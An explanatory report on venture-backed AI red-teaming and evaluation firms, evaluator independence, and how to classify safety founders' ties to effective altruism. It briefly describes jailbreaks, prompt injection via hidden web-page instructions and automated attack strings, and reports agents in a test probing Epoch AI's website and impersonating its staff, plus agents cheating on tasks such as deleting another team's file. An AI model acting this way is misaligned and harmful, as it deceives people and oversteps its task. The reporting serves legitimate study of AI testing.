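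That December, MLCommons (2025) published draft principles for judging agents by level. At the lowest level, an agent "may be capable" of the task, and at the next, it must be correct in usual circumstances. MLCommons plans to develop tests first for the systems closest to reaching the market, whereas METR chooses what to test by how much harm an ability could do, even if no customer wants it. An agent that reliably issues refunds could pass an MLCommons test and still concern METR.

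Encode co-sponsored SB 53, which became law in California in 2025 and was a narrower successor to SB 1047. It had also filed a court brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company. OpenAI then subpoenaed Encode and several other critics, including AI safety groups, in part to find out whether Musk was funding them. Encode said he was not funding it.

The old dispute over extinction risk continued in print. In *The AI Con* (2025), DAIR's research director, Alex Hanna, and the linguist Emily Bender argued that predictions of AI catastrophe are another form of hype, because they make AI products seem more powerful than they are. AI Now's report *Artificial Power* (2025) criticized what it called the mythology of AGI. But in November 2026 AI Now published a guest report on whether AI companies' corporate structures hold them to their missions, the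 issue over which Encode had gone to court.

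## Venture-backed evaluation and red-teaming firms

Some evaluation organizations are companies that sell their tests to AI developers and other businesses. They raise money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and profit if they later sell those shares for more.

Their main service is red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults. A red-teamer might use a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training, to try to get help with a chemical weapon. In prompt injection, another common attack, the tester hides an instruction in a web page and checks whether an AI agent that reads the page follows it. Red-teamers study what an attacker can make a model do, which matters to any business that uses AI, while METR and Apollo Research mostly study what a model can do, or tends to do, by itself.

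### How a commercial tester forms

Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou founded Gray Swan AI in 2024, building on their own research. Fredrikson and Kolter, both professors at Carnegie Mellon University, had spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack, according to Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. In 2023, they and Zou, a doctoral student, worked with a researcher from the Center for AI Safety on a program that automatically found strings of odd-looking text. When the team added these strings to harmful requests, several companies' chatbots complied. AI developers learned from this work that they had a problem to fix and which researchers understood it.

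An online directory entry, *gray swan ai*, reports that Pillar VC led Gray Swan's seed round, its first round of professional investment, and that the company had raised about $5.5 million in total. The entry is weak evidence because it mixes up what Gray Swan's two main products do.

In May 2026 Gray Swan raised a $40 million Series A co-led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. By then it had more than 20 customers, and AI developers had cited its work in 11 recent system cards, the reports they publish about new models. These citations help it sell its product elsewhere. A partner at Wing said corporate security teams were starting to expect the same standard of testing that AI developers get.

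Irregular, an Israeli firm formerly called Pattern Labs, was founded in 2023 and tests whether a model can get past antivirus software or run a cyberattack by itself, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Irregular (2025) first announced funding in September 2025, when it reported raising $80 million and already having annual revenue in the millions. The $80 million combined its seed and Series A rounds, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised on the deal, so the total doesn't show who invested first. *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) cites a source who said the deal valued the company at $450 million.

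| Firm | Founders | Main known investment | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan AI | Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter, Andy Zou | $40 million in 2026, led by Wing and Madrona | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| Haize Labs | Leonard Tang, Richard Liu, Steve Li | $12.5 million in 2024 from General Catalyst | OpenAI, Air Canada, Deloitte, Epic Games |
| Irregular | Dan Lahav, Omer Nevo | $80 million in 2025, led by Sequoia and Redpoint | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, governments |
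| Virtue AI | Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin, Sanmi Koyejo | $30 million in 2025, led by Lightspeed and Walden Catalyst | Mainly businesses that use AI |

The details for Haize are the least certain. Those about its seed investment and customers come from a job board's profile, Simplify's *Haize Labs*. AI Engineer's *Haize Labs* puts the founding in 2023, a year earlier than news reports of its sale do. Soma Capital also lists Haize in its portfolio and may have invested before General Catalyst.

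### Founders and investors

Gray Swan and Virtue AI came out of adversarial machine learning, the academic study of how to fool AI systems and defend them. All four of Virtue AI's founders are professors, and one of them, Dawn Song, advised Dan Hendrycks during his doctorate at Berkeley. Tang and his co-founders at Haize were much younger and had no comparable record.

Irregular sells security, but its founders had worked mainly in AI, Lahav at IBM and Nevo at Google. AISLE, which uses AI to find and fix flaws in software, is a better example of a company started by security professionals. Its founders include Ondřej Vlček, who had run the antivirus company Avast, and Jaya Baloo, who had been Avast's security chief. Their co-founder, Stanislav Fort, was an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

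Fewer of these founders came from the AI safety community. The clearest case is Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which became a company and raised money from investors in 2026. Gray Swan is also linked to that community through Zou's work with the Center for AI Safety, but his co-founders were established academics well before the center opened.

Most of the money came from general venture funds. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* explains the firm's investment in Gray Swan by arguing that businesses want to use AI agents but can't yet secure them, so a company that solves the problem should have many buyers. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* attributes the firm's interest to the team's work inside leading AI companies, which lets it see new threats early. An investor could accept either argument without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

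A few investors make safety their stated purpose. Geoff Ralston, who later gave money to AVERI, started the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025 to back very young companies. Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures also help founders start safety organizations, including for-profit ones. Gray Swan and Irregular named none of the three as investors in their announcements. Safety-minded investors may still matter more for earlier-stage companies, which have no sales to show a fund like Sequoia.

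### Ryan Kidd's case for more founders

Ryan Kidd co-leads MATS, the mentoring program that Hobbhahn attended. In 2025 he argued that the safety community undervalues founders. He wrote that researchers and prolific writers get the status, so people who could build organizations either do research or leave the field. Kidd traces this to effective altruism and rationalism, whose early members were mostly academics and technology workers and admired original ideas more than the ability to raise money and manage people. Grantmakers made the problem worse by sometimes deliberately slowing the growth of new groups.

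Kidd also thinks that people who worry about AI catastrophe are often skeptical and cautious, while venture capitalists like people who take risks. He fears that if the safety community doesn't produce founders, people who care less about safety will get the investment and the customers.

According to Kidd's figures from MATS, applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from trainees 1.8-fold, but the supply of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but at that last rate it would become about six times larger. Growing tenfold would require about 1.33-fold growth a year, which seems within reach, while growing a hundredfold would require nearly 1.8-fold.

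Kidd and Hobbhahn both faced the objection that good research ideas are the real shortage. Kidd replies that several areas, including AI control and interpretability, could use many more people. Some people worry that fast growth would lower the field's quality. He thinks training programs and funders can prevent this by keeping their standards high, and that the field would gain overall even if the average researcher were somewhat weaker. He points to the companies that came through the startup accelerator Y Combinator to counter the idea that great founders succeed without help.

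Kidd acknowledges a personal interest, since he founds and runs organizations of this kind. His argument also applies better to nonprofits and training programs than to venture-backed testers. Low status among AI safety researchers can't have held back Kolter or Fredrikson, who made their careers elsewhere. And a company that takes investors' money is still free to leave safety work if it finds a better market.

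### New firms and acquisitions in 2026

In September 2026, Beacon Software bought Haize Labs, which had done red-teaming for leading AI developers, for an undisclosed price. *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Haize's team now does AI research for Beacon, which owns 45 software companies serving customers "from campgrounds to construction companies". Tang said that making AI useful to ordinary businesses was the harder problem.

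General Catalyst had invested in both Haize, the seller, and Beacon, the buyer. Three months before the sale, it was a lead investor in Beacon's $225 million round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beacon raises $225M to acquire and optimize software companies* (2026). Without the price, outsiders can't tell whether Haize sold because it was thriving or struggling. The sale probably leaves AI developers with one fewer outside tester.

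Other companies also made acquisitions that year. In August, Anaconda, which makes tools for programmers, bought the AI security firm Enkrypt AI, and Dynatrace agreed to pay about $915 million for Arize, whose software helps businesses evaluate their AI applications. Whiting (2026), in *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*, describes fast-growing demand for such tools. In October, the AI developer Cohere agreed to buy AISLE, one of the startups Kidd had cited as a promising sign, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*. OpenAI has also bought a testing company, Promptfoo.

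If a developer buys an evaluation firm, the firm may do better work with full access to the developer's systems, but outsiders can no longer treat its findings as independent. Its other customers may also hesitate to show their models to a competitor's subsidiary.

New testing firms keep appearing, including Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation. In October 2026, AI agents in one of its alignment evaluations probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch AI staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents reached no private data. A tester of any legal form can harm people who never agreed to take part if it lets agents use the internet.

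### Who pays, and what they want

A developer that orders a private red-teaming exercise wants the testers to find faults so that it can fix them. Its incentive changes when it plans to publish the results, because it would rather cite good ones. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, for example, offers "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card".

Gray Swan also sells Cygnal, which blocks attacks, and a training method that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove. It can therefore profit from alarming results, which help sell protection, as well as from reassuring ones. Its reputation limits how far it can favor either kind of result, since a developer gains little by citing a tester that nobody believes.

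Nonprofits depend on donors, some of whom work for the companies being tested. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. All of this was unrestricted donations, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. As of the policy's last update, Transluce had done no paid evaluations, but it allows them if both sides disclose the payment. Gray Swan and Irregular disclose less in their funding announcements, which name developers as customers but don't give each one's share of revenue.

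AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, proposes common rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. They could accept payment that didn't depend on their findings, but couldn't have "other significant commercial business" with the company. Under that rule, Gray Swan would have trouble serving as an embedded evaluator for a developer that also bought its safety training.

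Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar test: evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A startup with a few large customers might fail it. Anthropic's evaluators include two nonprofits, METR and SecureBio, but also Accenture, a consulting company that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. That looks like the kind of other business the letter objects to, though Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic for income.

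*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has set its own terms, which give it time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often agree to such delays because publishing a working attack too early would help criminals. The delay also gives the company some control over when bad news appears.

Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the nonprofits are too close to the industry to be independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points to donors with ties to AI companies and to people who move between the companies, grantmakers and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in the AI Evaluator Forum's conflict-of-interest standard, such as an employment check that misses recent jobs and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman's best point is that an evaluator,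 whether a company or a nonprofit, may soften a report for fear of not being invited back. These concerns are reasons for suspicion, but they aren't evidence that any evaluator has softened a report.

### Gray Swan's public tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free public record of its own tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases, and includes an independence policy, an explanation of its methods and a way to report errors. Publishing every result removes one problem with paid testing, because a developer can't choose which scores the public sees.

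One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

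Both companies are Gray Swan customers, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* identifies Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. These ties don't show that the ranking is wrong. Developers that pay for red-teaming may have safer models, partly because they have fixed what the testers found. Customers may also have an advantage on the jailbreak tests, since Gray Swan uses attacks from its public competitions in both the tracker and the testing it sells.

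In one of those competitions, which ran for 12 days in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes since 2024.

Gray Swan, like MLCommons, keeps its test items secret, so outsiders can't rerun the benchmarks exactly. Another evaluator could still build similar tests and check whether the ranking holds. This would be especially useful for one entry added on December 2, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that Gray Swan is now evaluating its own work alongside its customers'.

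## How to decide whether a founder is linked to effective altruism

Effective altruism has no leader or membership list, so any claim that a founder came out of it relies on indirect evidence. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes a nonprofit worker at an effective altruism conference, who called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". People can share those values without ever calling themselves effective altruists, or use the name for a few years and then drop it.

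Carelessly linking a founder to effective altruism could also damage their reputation, and founders who did come from the movement now have a reason to deny it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a Pentagon under secretary called the ideology "dangerous".

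### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists the evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it shows | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Public self-description | The founder accepted the label at the time | Treating one statement as permanent |
| Earlier paid work at an effective altruist or rationalist body | The founder worked on the network's projects with its people | Assuming that employees share their employer's beliefs |
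| Regular public participation, such as posts, talks or organizing events | The founder had a lasting interest in the ideas | Counting critics and one-time visitors |
| Sponsor or host | A body in the network thought the project fit its mission | Mistaking payroll services for a shared outlook |
| First funder | A grantmaker in the network thought the work was worth paying for | Attributing the funder's motives to the founder |
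| Shared board members | Someone from the network could oversee the organization | Treating a director's views as the founder's |

Self-description, paid work and participation are evidence about the founder, while a sponsorship, grant or board seat is evidence about the organization and usually reflects a decision that somebody else helped to make. These ties can overlap. For example, Redwood's grant from Open Philanthropy and the board seat taken by Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky were parts of one relationship.

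Paid work ranks high as evidence because it takes months or years and leaves a dated record. But Transformer points out that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Someone who wanted to work on the subject full time may therefore have had few other employers.

An employer counts as effective altruist if, when the founder worked there, it described itself that way or said it served the movement. Rationalist organizations such as MIRI also count, because the two networks have shared many people and donors. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) goes further and calls the whole rationalist community "the EA formation". Because we combine the two, a founder counted as "linked" may be a rationalist with no interest in effective giving. Readers who care only about effective altruism can leave out the rationalist jobs.

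Participation counts as a link only if it is regular, because almost anyone can join the movement's forums and courses. Completing a single careers course, as Dan Hendrycks did, isn't enough, and neither is having a forum account.

### A narrow rule and a broad rule

Under the narrow rule, a founder is linked to effective altruism only if, before founding the organization, they publicly accepted the label or held a paid job at an effective altruist or rationalist group. Any of the six kinds of evidence is enough under the broad rule.

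The broad rule also needs a cutoff, or a grant made in 2026 could change how the origin of a group founded in 2016 is classified. Evidence about the founder must again date from before the founding. A new organization often gets its sponsor, money and directors when it starts or soon afterwards, so for these the rule counts only the first sponsor, the first substantial funder and the first board.

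Consider an invented founder, Maya Lind:

| Date | Event | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Starts a doctorate in computer science | No link | No link |
| 2019 | Attends one effective altruist conference | No link | No link |
| 2021 | Joins an AI company as a researcher | No link | No link |
| March 2023 | Founds a testing nonprofit, with an effective altruist charity as its sponsor | No link | Link |
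| June 2023 | Gets the nonprofit's first grant, from Open Philanthropy | No link | Link |
| 2024 | Adds an Open Philanthropy employee to the original board | No link | No link |
| 2025 | Tells an interviewer she has been an effective altruist since college | Too late | Too late |

Lind is linked under the broad rule but not the narrow one, which misclassifies her if her 2025 statement is true. The cutoff is still worth keeping because people reinterpret their pasts and the advantages of claiming the label change over time. It applies equally to a founder who first denies the label years later.

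If Lind had also spent the summer of 2020 as a paid researcher at Rethink Priorities, the narrow rule would link her to effective altruism even if she had only needed a summer job and had a low opinion of the movement. The rule can therefore include people who never believed in effective altruism, as well as miss people who did.

### Hard cases

Some founders share many of the movement's ideas but reject the label. Hendrycks, for example, said he had never been an adherent. Shared ideas alone do not establish a link under either rule, because people such as Yoshua Bengio reached the same ideas by other routes. A founder who rejects the label but once worked for an effective altruist charity is still linked under the narrow rule, though any published classification should mention the denial.

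Other people leave the movement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a much-discussed case, though Anthropic is an AI developer rather than a nonprofit or an outside evaluator. eNCA describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who "now distances himself" from it, but its photo caption states that he denies any link. These claims differ because distancing himself implies that he was once close to the movement. A researcher would need the person's own dated statements to classify someone like this.

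A founder who was linked to effective altruism when the organization began remains linked after leaving the movement, because leaving doesn't change where the organization came from. If a founder publicly broke with the movement before the founding, an earlier self-description as an effective altruist no longer counts. The narrow rule would still link that founder if they had worked for an effective altruist charity, because the job may have supplied their training and contacts. A linked founder may therefore have stopped believing in the movement before starting the organization.

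A grant may also reflect academic merit rather than a connection to effective altruism. Campos and Schiff note that early funders of AI safety had to choose people "in the absence of established signals of credibility", since the field had no degree programs or proven successes. Those funders had to rely more on personal trust. A grant to an unknown founder is therefore better evidence of a connection than one to an established scientist like Stuart Russell. The broad rule counts both, which is one of its weaknesses. It does not count a fellowship that a founder held as a doctoral student.

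Many founders have several affiliations. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper that maps collaborations in AI safety research, finds that people with "hybrid credentials" connect universities with companies. Choosing a "main" affiliation for such people would let whoever does the counting decide the result. It is fairer to count a founder in every network for which there is good evidence, though the networks' shares may then add up to more than 100%.

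A job at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is especially hard to classify, because the institute was part of Oxford but had close ties to effective altruism. A researcher could count founders twice, first treating FHI as purely academic and then as an effective altruist organization, to see whether the result changes.

### Does the money settle it?

One argument is that an organization is effective altruist if an effective altruist funder pays for it. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts it this way: "Follow the money, and the circle increasingly ends at other effective altruists." If grants go mostly to insiders, receiving a grant suggests that the recipient is an insider. Timnit Gebru made a related complaint about donors' influence in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022).

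A grant is weaker evidence that a founder is an effective altruist when the funder also supports many founders who aren't. Suppose a field has 100 founders, half of them effective altruists, and its largest funder supports 40 of the effective altruists and 30 of the others. Of the 70 founders with grants, 40 are effective altruists, so learning that a founder has a grant raises the probability that they are an effective altruist only from 50% to 57%.

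Now suppose that 20 of the effective altruists and two of the others once worked for effective altruist charities. Of those 22 people, 91% are effective altruists, so having had such a job is much stronger evidence. But a count based on jobs alone would miss the other 30 effective altruists. These numbers are invented, but a real count that used this narrow rule could also be correct about most of the people it links to effective altruism and still be too low.

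Even when a grant is real, the recipient may be outside the movement, as OpenAI was when Open Philanthropy funded it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP, the news agency that produced eNCA's article, that for many years global health and development received much more of the movement's money than AI. A scientist who took some of that money to study malaria did not necessarily share the movement's moral philosophy.

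Critics have a stronger case when they write about influence. A founder who depends on one donor has a reason to choose work the donor likes, whatever the founder believes. Epoch AI, for example, depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy at first. The best measure of such dependence is the donor's share of the budget, which a reader can judge without knowing the founders' beliefs.

### Should only self-description count?

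The opposite argument is that founders know their own beliefs, and that outsiders who assign the label are using guilt by association. This is somewhat persuasive when politicians use the label as an insult. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on an effort to cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism".

The same pressure makes denials less reliable. In 2022, by contrast, founders could benefit from the label because sponsors and funders close to the movement were looking for new projects. A founder could have used the label in early 2022 and avoided it by 2026 without changing their beliefs. This is another reason to prefer statements from before the founding, though those can be self-interested too.

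Many founders have never said publicly whether they are effective altruists. If only self-description counted, the result would depend heavily on who writes blog posts and gives interviews. The narrow rule reduces this problem by also counting paid work, since even founders who say little in public usually have a public career history.

### How published accounts draw the line

Published accounts mostly define a field or a community, and few offer a test for individual founders. Campos and Schiff, for example, include everyone who tries to reduce extreme AI risks "through and with private philanthropy". Their definition covers a donor-funded researcher with no ties to effective altruism but leaves out an effective altruist who does similar work for a government.

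Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how people in AI safety produce and spread knowledge. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They looked for it in web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. This approach can explain how someone absorbs the movement's ideas without joining anything. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes people who came from computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy and read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*.

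Ahmed also told Overthink that the team started with the FTX Future Fund when it looked at who does AI safety work. That was a sensible way to find the community, but a search that starts with an effective altruist fund will turn up many effective altruists, so it can't show what share of the whole field they make up.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to the study by proposing a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials and document how they checked their claims, so that outsiders could challenge those claims. This would address the worry about a closed community without requiring anyone to decide who belongs to it.

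The "near-monoculture" criticism comes from an editorial in Science by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a summary on the website of Lazar's research group, they opposed a narrow technical approach and wanted more "sociotechnical" research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Counting founders can't fully test this criticism, because people from four different networks could all do the same kind of technical work.

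Robinson has said that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", since the movement has other causes. That is fair, but AI safety could still be mostly effective altruist.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on work by Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field's ideas through effective altruism, rationalism and transhumanism to eugenics. A history of ideas may help explain why a field asks certain questions, but it is a poor way to classify founders, because a student can work on alignment without knowing who coined the term or what else that person believed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simpler definition, under which a project is AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever community the researcher belongs to.

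Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a summary in Fortune (2023). Critics feared the fellows would draw Washington's attention toward long-term risks and away from other problems. Some effective altruists complained that the coverage made the funder and the movement look sinister, though one also thought funders' close relations with AI companies deserved discussion.

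The fellows' salaries are evidence of Open Philanthropy's reach in Washington but only weak evidence of what any fellow believed, since someone might apply simply to work in Congress. Critics disagreed about which network the money represented. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* tied the Horizon Institute, which placed fellows, to effective altruism. It also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who thought the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress. Stretton's main objection, that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest, applies whichever network the funder belongs to.

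### Friendships, marriages and private life

Both rules should use only public, professional evidence, such as signed statements, job histories, talks, tax filings and grant records. Friendships are a poor guide because counting them would link Rao, one of the movement's critics, to it. Over nearly 20 years of blogging, Rao befriended many rationalists, including "many deep insiders", and published guest posts by some of them. Yet the subtitle of Rao's 2026 essay is "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems."

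In describing effective altruism's ties to AI, eNCA mentions Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The marriage matters for financial conflicts of interest, but it isn't evidence of what either spouse believes.

Demographics can't identify members either. A 2024 survey cited by Forlini found that effective altruists were 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. Many people in technology fit that description and have no connection to the movement.

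*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026) mixes good evidence with bad. The article, published in the student-founded Stanford Review, investigates two nonprofits that supported an open letter by AI company employees. One was Guidelight AI Standards, led by Page Hedley and Steven Adler. Wang reports that Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruist conference in 2016 and was a director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. These are the right kind of facts, public and dated, but the Longview job would count under the narrow rule only if it came before Guidelight's founding.

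Wang's case against Adler is much weaker. It relies partly on a job at an institute whose founder Wang calls a "fellow effective altruist", which assumes what the article is meant to show about Adler. It also relies on a donation to a political committee that got most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic, but people give to the same political causes for many reasons.

The article also cites "close, personal relationships" and recent donors to Encode, the other nonprofit, although Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign about bail. It mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund closed more than a year before Hedley worked at Longview.

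## What share of organizations came from each network

Seven of the eight central organizations have a link to effective altruism or the rationalist community under the broad rule, which counts sponsors, first funders and first boards as well as the founders' own histories. The narrow rule requires a founder to have accepted the label or held a paid job in one of those networks, and public records establish this for only two organizations. For most of the other six, it is uncertain whether any founder meets the narrow rule.

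These results are an original tally, not the findings of a published study, and some of them depend on judgment calls.

### The eight organizations under both rules

Teams that left a host organization count from the year they left, and sponsored projects count from their launch. "Unclear" means the founders' known careers don't show which network the organization came from.

| Organization | Founders' earlier affiliations | Host or sponsor | First funder | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
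|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | MIRI; effective altruist organizing; a physics doctorate | None | Open Philanthropy | Linked | Linked |
| ARC | OpenAI; Berkeley; LessWrong; Open Philanthropy adviser | None | Unknown | Unclear | Linked |
| METR | DeepMind; OpenAI; effective altruism | ARC | Unclear, because early money came through ARC | Linked | Linked |
| Apollo Research | Tübingen; Epoch AI; Conjecture | Rethink Priorities | Open Philanthropy and SFF | Unclear | Linked |
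| FAR AI | Berkeley; DeepMind | None known | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |
| CAIS | Berkeley | None | FTX, almost certainly | Unclear | Linked |
| GovAI | Yale; FHI | FHI, then the Centre for Effective Altruism | Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, among others | Depends on FHI | Linked |
| Epoch AI | Aberdeen; MIT; FHI | Rethink Priorities | Open Philanthropy | Unclear | Linked |

Buck Shlegeris's job at MIRI establishes a link for Redwood. Whether METR has one depends on its founding date. The description of a conference talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023), says that Beth Barnes "got into EA" around 2014 through GiveWell and Giving What We Can. It appeared in May 2023, four months before her team announced its plan to leave ARC. If METR is dated from 2022, when the team started work inside ARC, the statement comes too late to count, and Redwood is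 the only organization with an established link.

ARC is the most likely of the unclear cases to be linked. An earlier version of the EA Forum entry on Paul Christiano, apparently written while he still ran a team at OpenAI, listed him as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a research associate at FHI. He seems to have held both roles before founding ARC, but the entry doesn't show whether either was paid. Filan also introduced him as a co-founder of the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a math program for high school students. That suggests a closer tie to the rationalists than his LessWrong posts alone do, but it doesn't prove he had a paid job.

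A mechanical reading of the narrow rule could misclassify Apollo. Marius Hobbhahn had worked at Epoch AI, a project sponsored by Rethink Priorities, which employed the researchers on its sponsored projects. If Rethink Priorities was formally his employer, he had held a paid job at an effective altruist charity, but only because it handled Epoch's payroll. Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) appealed to the effective altruist community for more safety organizations, but it appeared four months after Apollo's launch, too late to count under either rule.

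Dan Hendrycks of CAIS has no qualifying job or statement, but his co-founder's earlier career is unknown. FAR AI is the only organization whose result is unclear under both rules. Longterm Wiki dates FAR AI's founding to July 2022, and Adam Gleave's known support from Open Philanthropy before then was a doctoral fellowship, which neither rule counts.

GovAI's network depends on how one classifies FHI, where Allan Dafoe worked before GovAI became independent. Epoch also has a founder from FHI, Tamay Besiroglu, but it's unclear whether his role there was a paid job. GovAI's early donors are hard to identify. LittleSis, a database of connections among influential people and organizations, lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as a GovAI donor, but the center was also GovAI's temporary sponsor, so the entry may refer to money it passed on from other donors.

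If L of N organizations have an established link to a network and U are unclear, the true share is between L/N, if none of the unclear organizations is linked, and (L+U)/N, if all of them are.

- **Narrow rule, with FHI as academic:** L is 2 and U is 5, so the share is between 25% and 88%.
- **Narrow rule, with FHI as effective altruist:** GovAI becomes linked, so L is 3 and the share is between 38% and 100%.
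- **Broad rule:** L is 7 and U is 1, so the share is between 88% and 100%.

The broad rule gives a much higher minimum because it counts outside support. Only Redwood, ARC and METR have an established link through a founder's own history. Apollo, CAIS, GovAI and Epoch have an established link only through a sponsor, funder or board. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of what founders believed, though it is more useful to people who think donors decide which founders get to build an organization. At least five of the eight got their first substantial money from an effective altruist or rationalist funder, and none of the other three is known to have got it elsewhere.

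### Shares for all four networks

The next table uses only the founders' affiliations. A doctorate or university research post counts as academic, and a job at an AI company counts as industry. GovAI doesn't count as industry, because Dafoe's move to DeepMind prompted the group's independence and was not part of its background. Effective altruist and rationalist affiliations can include advisory work and regular participation, so ARC counts in all four networks.

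The "counted in full" columns count an organization once in every network its founders belonged to. The "split equally" columns divide one point per organization equally among those networks. ARC counts as a quarter of a point in each of four networks, Redwood as a third of a point in each of three, and CAIS as a full point in the academic network.

| Network | Counted in full | Split equally | Counted in full, with FHI also effective altruist | Split equally, with FHI also effective altruist |
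|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 7 of 8 (88%) | 57% | 7 of 8 (88%) | 45% |
| Industry | 4 of 8 (50%) | 22% | 4 of 8 (50%) | 22% |
| Effective altruist | 3 of 8 (38%) | 14% | 5 of 8 (63%) | 26% |
| Rationalist | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7% | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7% |

The academic network ranks first in every column, partly because it is easy to qualify for. Nate Thomas's doctorate, for example, was in physics and does little to explain how Redwood came to work on AI safety. If his doctorate were excluded, the academic count would be six of eight, still the highest. Doctorates are also easier to trace than ties to a movement, so the academic figure is close to complete, while the figures for effective altruists and rationalists are minimums.

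Splitting the points makes effective altruism's share look smaller because its founders tended to have other affiliations. The points for Redwood, ARC and METR are each split among at least two networks, while academia gets the full point for CAIS based on one founder's known career. An equal split also gives a short stint at DeepMind the same weight as a six-year doctorate.

The shares also depend on the number of categories. The effective altruist and rationalist networks overlap so much that some people would treat them as one. They have a combined 21% of the points as two networks but would have 17% as one, even with the same organizations and founders. The full count has the opposite fault of crediting a network for any founder who passed through it, but a network's full count doesn't change when someone redraws the boundary between two others.

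### McAleese's list of the field

Eight organizations are too few to represent the whole field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has a much longer list. It estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It also estimates that the number of technical organizations had grown by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

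McAleese found the organizations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data. McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the final figure for each organization "an intuitive guess". For broader institutions, McAleese also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

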